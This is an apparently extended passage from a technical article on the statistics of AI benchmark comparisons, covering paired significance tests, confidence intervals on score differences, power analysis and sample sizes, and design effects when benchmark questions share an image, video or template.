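The same two accuracies can therefore come with strong evidence that A is better or with almost none. A's lead is significant in the exact test only if A has at most two losses, which means B also failed at least 17 of the 19 questions A got wrong. That much overlap is plausible if A is a lightly retrained version of B, but much less so if two companies built the models separately. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether the errors overlap that much.

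Total scores can still settle some comparisons, because the real table must lie between the two extremes. If the two models' errors add up to no more than the number of questions, the worst case for A is that the models never miss the same question, so each of B's errors is a win for A and each of A's errors is a loss. With B at 164 correct, a lead of five questions or fewer is never significant, and a lead of 14 or more (7.3 points) always is. Between 6 and 13 questions, it depends on the overlap. Wu and Xie's original system beat GPT-4V on V* Bench by 144 to 105, so the worst case is 86 wins and 47 losses. That gives a p-value of about 0.001, so their claim holds even without per-question results.

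For the cases in between, a reader can fall back on treating the two scores as independent, which sets their correlation to zero. In the example, the standard error is then 3.3 points and p is about 0.21. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested nine published language-model scores this way because the per-question results were not public. He notes that a paired test would be more powerful if the same questions tend to be hard for both models. A non-significant result from the independent test is therefore only weak evidence that the models are equally accurate, since a paired test might well show a significant gap.

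Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version for small sets, which draws many values from each model's posterior distribution and subtracts B's from A's. When A scores 172 and B scores 164, A is ahead in about 89% of draws. In their simulations of independent comparisons, the intervals from this method had close to the intended coverage at every size, while coverage from the usual formula fell far short on small sets.

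Such workarounds should seldom be necessary. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) notes that every evaluation of a vision-language model already produces a result for each question, but that leaderboards reduce these results to one score and then discard them.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, but the bars can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide to common misreadings, gives an example with two independent estimates. Their 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap, yet the test for a difference gives p = 0.03.

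Requiring that two models' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two half-widths together. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of one score. A gap of 2.77 standard errors is therefore enough for significance at the 5% level.

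The check is even less reliable when both models answer the same questions. In the example above, the Wilson interval is 85.0% to 93.5% for A and 80.2% to 90.1% for B, so each interval contains the other model's score. The guide notes that for independent estimates, this would guarantee a p-value above 0.05. But if A's eight-question lead comes from eight wins and no losses, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.008. Separate error bars are useful for judging each score, but comparing the models requires an interval on the difference.

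### The simulations for paired comparisons

The paired standard error has the same weakness on small sets as the formula for one score. If two models get the same questions right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. If one model has four wins and no losses against another on V* Bench, the interval runs from 0.1 to 4.1 points and excludes zero, although the exact test gives p = 0.125.

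Bowyer and colleagues extended their coverage simulations to pairs of models, keeping the same benchmark sizes and evenly spread accuracies. They gave each pair a correlation, usually positive, and used it to draw two random numbers per question, one for each model. They counted an answer as correct if its number was above zero, and set the average of each model's numbers to give the intended accuracy. On the small benchmarks, every non-Bayesian interval they tried, including the paired formula and the bootstrap, contained the true difference in accuracy much less often than intended.

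Their alternative is a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, calculates the probability of the observed two-by-two table under each combination, and then resamples the combinations in proportion to these probabilities. The interval is the middle 95% of the accuracy differences in the resampled combinations. The share of these combinations in which A has the higher accuracy is the probability that A is the better model.

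The Bayesian interval had better coverage on small sets, although the choice of prior in the main simulation again favoured it. With other distributions of accuracy, its coverage still approached the target at least as quickly as that of the paired formula. Another simulation used fixed accuracies, with 3,000 datasets for each pair of models. The two methods had very similar coverage when the models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian interval was more robust when the models differed by three or eight points. Its advantage is therefore mostly in estimating the size of a gain, and less in deciding whether there is one.

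The prior also fits most real comparisons poorly. It treats the two accuracies as unrelated, which implies an average difference of 33 points, far more than the usual difference between two versions of the same model.

### What a non-significant result means

An ordinary p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never in favour of it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. A p-value above 0.05 therefore doesn't show that two models perform equally well, though authors sometimes report it that way. On a small benchmark, a high p-value is the expected result even when one model is clearly better.

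*PriorProof* (2026), which introduces an automatic measure of how novel the techniques in a mathematical proof are, contains a typical case. On a test of 76 items, the best language-model setup was right on 15 that the new measure got wrong, and the new measure was right on 8 that the language model got wrong. The exact p-value is 0.21. The language model leads by 9.2 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 21.4 points by the paired formula. These results don't show that the two methods are equal, because a true gap of 18 points would fit the data about as well as a gap of zero.

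The interval shows which differences remain plausible. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) compares models that answer questions about videos. On 547 questions from the benchmark Video-MME, InternVL2 scored 60.3% and a Qwen model 64.4%, with p = 0.09. The 95% interval for InternVL2's score minus Qwen's runs from −8.6 to +0.4 points. InternVL2 is therefore unlikely to be better by more than half a point, but it could easily be several points worse. Values outside the interval are not strictly disproved, because the 95% threshold is arbitrary and the calculation depends on assumptions, such as that the questions are independent.

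Even when two models nearly tie, their true accuracies may differ considerably. On the perception half of ViEBench, Qwen3-VL-8B got one more question right than the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the interval on the difference runs from about 8 points in favour of the larger model to 10 points in favour of the smaller one.

Showing that two models are practically equal requires an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two tests then check whether the true difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one. If both succeed at the 5% level, which normally means that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins, the models count as equivalent. *Accuracy Without Grounding* did this for two models that received a black screen instead of the video.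 With a margin of five points either way, the p-value was 0.031, which supports practical equivalence. The models could still differ by a few points, which many papers would report as a gain.

Small benchmarks can rarely support even a claim that two models are equivalent. On 50 questions, two models with identical scores would pass a five-point equivalence test, by the usual formula, only if each correctly answered at most one question that the other got wrong.

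## How many questions a gain of a given size needs

Before comparing two models, a planner can use a power analysis to calculate how many questions the comparison needs. Its inputs are the significance level, the power, the size of the true gain and the disagreement rate, which is the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. The significance level is conventionally 5% and the power 80%, so the planner has to supply only the gain and the disagreement rate.

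### Deriving the number

Let δ be the true gain and d the disagreement rate, both as fractions, so a gain of three points is 0.03. In this notation, the variance of the question scores behind the paired standard error (+1, −1 or 0) is d if the models are equally accurate, and d − δ² if the new one is better by δ. On n questions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A gain is significant at the 5% level if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 × √(d/n).
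2. Measured gaps scatter around δ with a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n), and 80% of them lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below δ.
3. The power is therefore 80% when that point coincides with the threshold in step 1, which means δ − 0.842 × √((d − δ²)/n) = 1.96 × √(d/n).

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

For a five-point gain and 20% disagreement, the bracketed term is 0.877 + 0.374 = 1.251. Its square is 1.564, and dividing by 0.0025 gives 626 questions. Because δ² is usually much smaller than d, n is approximately 7.85 × d/δ². Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed, and doubling the disagreement rate doubles it. Raising the power to 90% requires about a third more questions.

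Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses the same formula. Other formulas are also used, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that they give slightly different numbers and that none is clearly best.

| Questions needed (5% significance, 80% power) | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% disagreement | 979 | 434 | 155 | – | – |
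| Paired, 10% disagreement | 1,960 | 870 | 312 | 77 | – |
| Paired, 20% disagreement | 3,923 | 1,742 | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| Paired, 30% disagreement | 5,885 | 2,614 | 940 | 234 | 57 |
| Unpaired, old model at 85% | 4,724 | 2,036 | 686 | 141 | – |
| Unpaired, old model at 70% | 8,080 | 3,554 | 1,251 | 294 | 62 |

The dashes mark impossible combinations. Two accuracies can't differ by more than the share of questions on which the models disagree, and no model can score above 100%.

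The paired rows are slightly optimistic for anyone who plans to use the exact McNemar test. In the calculations of Fagerland and colleagues, a 25-point difference took 42 pairs on average with the approximate version of the test, 43 with mid-p and 49 with the exact version. (These are averages over 15 scenarios, and they warn against planning a study with them.)

### Finding the disagreement rate

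The disagreement rate is the hardest input to guess, and it varies widely between pairs of models even on one benchmark. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the second- and third-ranked models disagreed on 3% of the questions, and the fifth and sixth on 26%. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 580 questions for the first pair and about 5,100 for the second.

For the same reason, a smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) re-examined several ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Injecting extra evidence changed few answers, with disagreement rates of 2.5% to 7.5%. A 3.0-point gain from injection was therefore better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from better frame selection on the same number of questions.

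Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest three ways to estimate the rate. The best is to run both models on validation data, a separate set of similar questions. They checked this with 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and agreement between models on the validation set predicted agreement on the test set almost perfectly (r = 0.99). The second way is a regression on past results. On a group of text benchmarks, they found that

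agreement ≈ 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (gain)

If the old model scores 90% and the hoped-for gain is three points, the regression predicts 8.2% disagreement between the models, so the test needs about 710 questions. The regression is based on ten strong text models from 2020 or earlier, so it is only a rough guide for today's vision-language models. The paper's last resort is a mid-range default.

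The two accuracies also limit the rate. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives the limits as

|p_A − p_B| ≤ d ≤ p_A + p_B − 2 × p_A × p_B

The upper limit is the rate for two models whose results are unrelated. The rate could be higher if each model tended to succeed where the other fails, but that is rare. For accuracies of 85% and 87%, d lies between 2% and 24%, so the number of questions needed is between about 390 and 4,700.

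The unpaired formula gives 4,724 questions for the same two accuracies, nearly the same as that upper figure, because pairing doesn't help when the models' results are unrelated. Pairing usually helps a lot. Across 40 real pairs of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test (range 1.33 to 5.39). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

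### The minimum detectable gain

Most researchers use an existing benchmark, so they can't choose n. They can turn the calculation round and ask for the smallest true gain that the benchmark would detect with 80% power. The shortcut version is

minimum detectable gain ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

The table uses the full formula, which gives slightly lower values for large gains. A dash means that no possible gain reaches 80% power.

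| Questions | 5% disagreement | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | – | – | – | 26.9 points |
| 50 | – | – | 17.3 points | 21.2 points |
| 100 | – | 8.8 points | 12.4 points | 15.2 points |
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points | 8.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |

With 30 questions, a gain is reliably detectable only if the models disagree on well over 20% of the questions, and even then it must be about 27 points. A set this small can do little more than distinguish a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Fifty questions are enough to detect gaps of around 20 points, which can occur between experts and models or between model generations.

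With 100 questions, the smallest detectable gain is roughly 9 to 15 points. That many questions may be enough to show that a model has acquired a new skill, but the gain from an ordinary improvement in training method will usually be too small to detect. With 200 questions, about the size of V* Bench, ViEBench and MM-Vet, the smallest detectable gain falls to between 4 and 11 points, and the low end applies only if the new model is a lightly changed version of the old one.

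Test sets of these four sizes are all too small to reliably detect a true gain of three points. Detecting one would take about 260 questions even if the new model correctly answered every question the old one did. At 5% disagreement, detecting the 1.4-point lead that Lin and colleagues reported on V* Bench would take about 2,000 questions, ten times the size of the benchmark.

The minimum detectable gain refers to the true gain, but it is easy to misapply to the measured one. Sabr Research wrongly writes that any reported gap below it is within the noise. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 200 questions, and the new one wins 27 and loses 13. Its lead is seven points, below the 8.8 in the table, yet the exact test gives p = 0.038. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The minimum detectable gain is larger, at 2.80 standard errors, because measured gaps often fall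 below the true one.

A true gain of 70% of the minimum detectable gain still has about an even chance of being significant, and gains between 70% and 100% of the minimum are found more often than missed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* is therefore right that effects below the minimum can be detected, but slightly off in describing them as "only more often missed than found".

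### Power analysis in language research

Card and colleagues wrote in 2020 that language researchers had largely ignored power analysis, which is routine in medicine. They gave the example of a test set of 500 items, a true gain of two points and models that agree on 90% of the items. In their simulations, McNemar's test detected this gain only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 items the power was nearly 80%, which fits the 1,960 in the table above. They note that 500 items would be enough if the gain were four points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of the items. The formula gives 489 questions for both cases.

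They then looked at GLUE, a collection of text-understanding tasks that was the standard measure of progress at the time. For each task, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test set would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| GLUE task | Average claimed gain (points) | Detectable gain (points) | Points left to a perfect score | Test questions |
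|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 1.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 147 |
| MRPC | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 1,725 |
| SST-2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1,821 |
| RTE | 3.9 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 3,000 |
| QNLI | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5,463 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed gain was well below the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. On WNLI, the best model was only 5.5 points short of a perfect score, so a new model had to be almost perfect to have a good chance of a significant gain. MRPC and SST-2 are larger, but gains on them had shrunk to fractions of a point, which was still too small to detect reliably.

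Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what one would have shown. By their estimate, only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. They recommend running a power analysis before an evaluation, and expanding or retiring test sets that can no longer detect typical improvements. (A weak test also exaggerates the gains that do reach significance, which a later section covers.)

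### The rule of 1,000 questions

A common rule of thumb is that a benchmark needs at least 1,000 questions. According to the documentation of LMMs-Eval, a toolkit for testing models on images, video and audio, reliable benchmarks need more than 1,000, and the toolkit's statistics are based on Miller's work.

Miller derives the figure from one example. He wants to detect a three-point difference with 80% power at the 5% level. He assumes that each question's score is the model's probability of answering correctly, which removes the luck of a single answer. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, and their correlation is 0.5. He puts the variance of the score differences at 1/9, so that

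n = 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969

He calls the inputs fictional but reasonable, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

The variance is wrong, through the same slip that affected his example of pairing. Under his assumptions it is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and the answer is 727 questions. But most benchmarks grade one answer per question as right or wrong, and this adds far more variance than the correction removes. With the same spread of difficulty and the same correlation, two models would disagree on 42% of the questions, and a three-point gain would take about 3,600. (Repeated answers reduce this number, as a later section explains.)

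The figure of 969 is about right when models give single answers and disagree on 11% of the questions, a case Miller did not describe. Two strong models could plausibly disagree at that rate, so the rule is a better default for three-point gains than its derivation suggests.

The 1,000-question rule can be far off for other gains. LMMs-Eval gives a two-point improvement as its example of an effect to plan for, and 1,000 questions are enough to detect that only if the models disagree on at most about 5% of them. At 20% disagreement it takes 3,923 questions, so the rule is much too lax. The rule is too strict for a ten-point gain, which needs 155 questions at the same disagreement rate and fewer than 800 even if the two models disagree on every question.

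*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) argues more generally that no single test-set size can suit every purpose, because ranking models, selecting one and checking progress during development require different levels of statistical power. Benchmark makers would do better to publish the minimum detectable gain for a few disagreement rates and let users decide whether it is small enough for their purpose.

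### A large gap and a small one on 50 scans

Radiology's Last Exam, the set of 50 scans, shows how much the size of the gap matters. Partly correct answers earned half credit, and each model's score is the average of three runs.

| Reader | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists (average of four) | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees (average of four) | 45% | 39–52% |
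| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |

The radiologists led GPT-5 by 53 points. If graders had marked every answer right or wrong and the two sets of results were unrelated, the formula would require about 16 scans for a gap this large. The exact test would need a few more, but 50 were more than enough. The trainees' 15-point lead over GPT-5 is also well supported. Datta and colleagues compared readers case by case with a rank-based paired test, and the trainees differed significantly from each model after correction for multiple comparisons (p ≤ 0.010).

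GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are one point apart, which is equivalent to half a scan. A benchmark would need about 15,700 scans to detect a true one-point gap between models that disagree on 20% of questions scored right or wrong. The order of these two models in the table is therefore almost no evidence of which is more accurate.

In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new model scored 51% on the same scans. This was 21 points above GPT-5, about the minimum detectable gain for 50 questions at 30% disagreement. But the model's lead over the trainees, which the title emphasizes, was only six points, or three scans' worth of credit. Datta and colleagues called the results significant without reporting a statistical test, so they may have meant only that the results were important.

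The published figures give a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the model's lead over the trainees. The trainees' interval implies a standard error of 3.3 points. For a model that scores 51% on 50 right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is 7.1 points. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, the gap has a standard error of about six points, as large as the lead. Half credits would reduce that error somewhat, but probably not enough to make the lead statistically significant. Three more runs through Google's API averaged 57%, and a 12-point lead would be about two standard errors, which is moderate evidence.

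The original paper also reports the trainees' score inconsistently. It gives them 57% on 24 CT scans, 58% on 13 MRI scans and 53% on 13 X-rays, which averages to 56%, but its overall table says 45%. If 56% is correct, the trainees were ahead of the 51% score and level with the 57% score. The discrepancy is too small to affect the radiologists' lead over every 2025 model in the table, but it does undermine the claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees.

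### The case for small expert sets

Some benchmark makers defend small test sets by saying that expert questions are scarce and the effects they look for are large. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle questions of authorisation, has 45 scenarios and includes a power analysis for the exact test. The minimum detectable gain is about 18.5 points if two systems disagree on ten scenarios, and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45. The paper describes the set as small but adequate for the effects behind its main claims.

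Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, make a different argument for an even smaller set. They collected 32 real patient cases with medical images, each with a feature known to mislead simple pattern matching, and describe the suite as "built for depth rather than volume". Experts graded 224 answers from seven AI systems, but a comparison between any two systems still rests on 32 cases. At 30% disagreement, that comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 26 points or more.

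But a benchmark like this can support a claim that models often fail. If a system got 8 of 32 cases right, the Wilson interval would be 13% to 42%, and a reader could conclude that it fails on more than half of cases of this kind. Expert comments on each error can also show how a model goes wrong, which is useful even when the score is imprecise. Requiring 1,000 rare cases before anyone publishes such findings would make little sense.

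The defence is sound as long as the expectation of a large effect comes from somewhere other than the result, such as a pilot study or an earlier benchmark. Measuring a 25-point gap and then noting that the set was large enough to detect 25 points adds nothing, because, as Card and colleagues explain, power calculated from the observed effect is only another way of writing the p-value. The defence also covers only large effects. A 50-question benchmark whose size is justified by the gap between experts and models is still too small to rank models that are two points apart.

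Large gaps can also close quickly. In the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, fewer than half of the 50 scans were enough to show that radiologists were better than GPT-5. The second version tests 16 models on 200 cases, and according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, is now nearly level with the human experts on raw accuracy. If the experts still lead by three points and disagree with the model on 20% of cases, confirming that lead would take about 1,700 cases.

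## When questions share an image, a video or a template

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that questions are drawn independently. Many multimodal benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about each image or video. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists ActivityNet-QA as having ten questions on each of its 800 videos. If a video is dark and shaky, a model will probably get several of its ten questions wrong for the same reason. Ten questions about ten different videos would therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on videos in general. V* Bench has only one question per photograph, so the earlier calculations for it are unaffected.

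### The design effect

The correlation within a group, written ρ, is the correlation between a model's scores on two questions from the same group. It is 1 if the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, and 0 if its result on one question says nothing about the others. For n questions in groups of m, the variance of the accuracy follows in three steps:

1. A single score has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong answers.
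2. The sum of the m scores in a group has variance mσ², plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of questions. That makes mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. The n/m groups are independent, so their variances add up to nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the accuracy, σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without the factor in brackets, this is the usual formula. The factor is called the *design effect*, and it leads to the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would give the same precision:

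effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

HR-Bench, for example, tests how well models perceive details in very large photographs. Models can favour certain answer positions, so Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, ask each question once per answer option, rotate the options each time and average the results. With four options, 200 questions produce 800 answers. If ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, and the 800 answers are worth about 258 independent questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is then ±4.9 points, whereas treating all 800 answers as independent would give ±2.8.

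Rotating the options still reduces the bias from answer positions, but it adds little precision. The effective number cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 286 here, however many orders the testers try. Li and colleagues list HR-Bench at 1,600 question-answer pairs, which matches 200 questions in four orders at two resolutions. Wang and colleagues made the lower-resolution images by cropping the higher-resolution ones, so the benchmark has only 200 different questions.

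### How multimodal benchmarks are grouped

Groups of two to four questions are common. MME has two questions per image, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". MMVP, from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), has 150 pairs of images, with one question per image. The images in each pair look different to people, but CLIP, a widely used image encoder, encodes them almost identically. Video-MME has three questions per video, and its successor, *Video-MME-v2* (2026), has four.

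Some groups are larger. *EgoIntent* (2026) tests whether models understand what a person is doing, and why, in 320 short steps cut from 32 first-person videos, an average of ten steps per video.

The table shows the effective number of questions for two assumed values of ρ. Where group sizes vary, it uses the average size, which slightly overstates the effective number.

| Benchmark | Groups | Questions | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.7 |
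|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 24 images | 60 | 46 | 29 |
| MMVP, scored by question | 150 image pairs | 300 | 250 | 176 |
| *EgoIntent* | 32 videos | 320 | 114 | 44 |
| HR-Bench, one resolution | 200 questions, four orders | 800 | 500 | 258 |
| MME | 1,187 images | 2,374 | 1,978 | 1,396 |
| Video-MME | 900 videos | 2,700 | 1,929 | 1,125 |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 800 videos | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,032 |
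| ActivityNet-QA | 800 videos | 8,000 | 2,857 | 1,096 |

ActivityNet-QA has three times as many questions as Video-MME, but at ρ = 0.7 it is slightly less precise because it has fewer videos.

### Scoring rules that remove the problem

On MMVP, a model earns credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Each pair then has a single right-or-wrong score, so the formulas for independent questions apply with n as the number of pairs. At a score of 50%, the interval for 150 pairs extends 8.0 points in each direction. Setting n to 300, the number of questions, would give 5.7 points, which is too narrow.

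Partial credit works too if every group receives one score. *Video-MME-v2* squares the share of correct answers in each group of four, so two correct answers earn a quarter of the credit. When each question in a group builds on the previous one, it counts only the answers before the first mistake. In both cases there are 800 scores, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √800. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which groups its questions about aerial videos, compares squared, unsquared and all-or-nothing scoring and finds that models rank in broadly the same order under all three.

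HR-Bench's averaging doesn't remove the problem by itself, but an analyst can remove it by averaging each question over its four orders and treating the results as 200 scores. The same method works for MME's subtask scores, where n is the number of images and each image contributes 0, 50 or 200 points for zero, one or two correct answers.

### Clustered standard errors

When groups differ in size, or an analyst wants to keep question-level scores, a *clustered standard error* makes the correction. Miller recommends it for any benchmark with related questions. For each group c, let D_c be the sum of the differences between its question scores and the overall average. Then

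SE = √(sum of D_c² over all groups) / n

For example, at an overall accuracy of 80%, a group of four with two correct answers has D = 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. If results within groups are unrelated, the positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the formula gives about the usual standard error. If the results are positively correlated, the differences add up and the standard error grows. The analyst can use the formula without knowing ρ.

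Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three text benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each maths problem in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ usual SE | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,034 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,891 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 707 |

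The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading-comprehension tests in the Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

If the groups were equal in size, these ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. Given the MGSM figure, 0.7 may be too high for HR-Bench, although translating a problem, as MGSM does, changes it more than reordering its options, as HR-Bench does.

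To compare two models, the analyst applies the same formula to the differences between their scores on each question. Some of the group effect cancels, because a video that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. But McNemar's test still assumes independent questions, and six wins from two videos are much weaker evidence than six wins from six videos. A permutation test can account for this by flipping the signs of all the differences in a group together. The earlier minimum of six wins then becomes a minimum of six groups that favour the new model.

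Grouping also raises the number of questions a benchmark needs. Detecting a five-point gain at 20% disagreement takes 626 independent questions. With ten questions per video and a ρ of 0.2 for the differences, it takes about 1,750 questions on 175 videos.

### Qiu's experiments with templates and repositories

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) tests whether researchers can predict this loss of precision before they run an evaluation. Its data are text and code, not images. The first experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. A small maths model answered every problem many times. Qiu then drew 100 problems at a time, 1,000 times, and varied only the number of templates they came from.

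| Templates × problems from each | Spread of the scores (standard deviation, points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary intervals missed the true value about half the time. A reader could not have told this from their width, which was about 13.5 points in every row. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. Writing more variants hardly helps, because going from five to ten problems per template reduces the spread by only about 2 per cent.

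Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 original questions and tested the prediction on templates based on 85 others. The predicted spread for ten templates was 3.49 times that for 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 random splits, and predictions for single splits were off by up to 16 per cent.

The simple design effect predicts a ratio of 2.77, which is too low because the 100-template test used a large share of the available templates. Qiu's fuller formula accounts for this with the finite-population correction described earlier. But for a claim about templates in general, 2.77 is the right factor for widening the interval.

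The second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The typical correlation within a repository was only 0.034, yet scores on 40 tasks from two repositories had a spread of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 random tasks. Public results from ten earlier AI systems predicted the typical increase in spread for 119 others to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. The increase varied considerably between systems, so the prediction is a planning figure for a typical system.

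Qiu also used a third set, MATH-500, to show how the formula can mislead. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, treating each combination of subject and level as a group predicted the extra spread well. But when Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals covered the true value 99% of the time. Images, videos and templates should therefore count as groups, because another version of the benchmark would contain different ones, but categories with fixed quotas, such as the perception and reasoning halves of ViEBench, should not.

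### When there are only a few groups

A clustered standard error uses the groups in the test to estimate how much groups vary in general. With few groups, that estimate is erratic and usually too low, because the formula measures each group's distance from an average computed from those same groups. If all the questions come from one group, their differences from the average sum to zero, so the standard error is zero.

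The bootstrap version of the method, which resamples whole groups, has the same weakness. Its coverage was 85% with ten templates in Qiu's maths experiment. On SWE-bench, it was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one.

A simple correction helps when the number of groups, G, is moderate. The analyst multiplies the clustered standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.26 for ten groups, 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two. The correction widens the interval by 22 per cent with ten groups, and would widen it by about 6 per cent with the 32 videos of *EgoIntent*, which resamples whole videos. Qiu mentions two more refined methods, the CR2 correction and the wild cluster bootstrap, but they also depend on the groups in the test.

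Qiu instead proposes taking ρ from earlier results or a pilot study and multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated maths tests and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. Coverage could be as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The method also needs a good estimate of ρ, and Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

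Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that treats each group as having its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy, and estimates the overall accuracy and the amount of scatter together. In their simulations on small sets, the usual and clustered intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should, while the Bayesian interval contained it as often as intended. The simulated data matched the method's assumptions, as in their other main simulations. With only one or two groups, the result would depend heavily on the prior, and the only real remedy is to collect more groups.

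### What carries over to images and video

The formulas apply to any kind of question, but ρ has to be measured again for each benchmark and model. For MME, readers can calculate it from the published results. Fu and colleagues report both the share of correct answers (ACC) and the share of images with both answers correct (ACC+), which gives

ρ = (ACC+ − ACC²) / (ACC × (1 − ACC))

On film posters, the model GIT2 had an ACC of 61.6% and an ACC+ of 51.0%, so ρ is 0.55 and the 294 questions give as much information as 189 independent ones. For LLaVA on landmarks, ρ is −0.06 and the grouping makes almost no difference. On counting, mPLUG-Owl had an ACC of 50% and an ACC+ of 0%, so it got exactly one question right for every image and ρ is −1. A model that always answers "yes" would get the same scores. Such a model scores 50% whichever images the benchmark contains, so the usual standard error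 of 6.5 points is far too large.

*Video-MME-v2* allows a rougher estimate. Squaring the share of correct answers in a group of four lowers the score even if the answers are unrelated. It would turn Gemini-3-Pro's ordinary accuracy of 66.1% into 49.3, so the model's group score of 49.4 isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistent answers, as the paper interprets it. On the groups with squared scoring, the model scored 50.8, which implies a ρ of about 0.09. This estimate is fragile because the paper doesn't give the ordinary accuracy for those groups alone. If that accuracy were two points higher, ρ would be about −0.06, and if it were two points lower, about 0.23.

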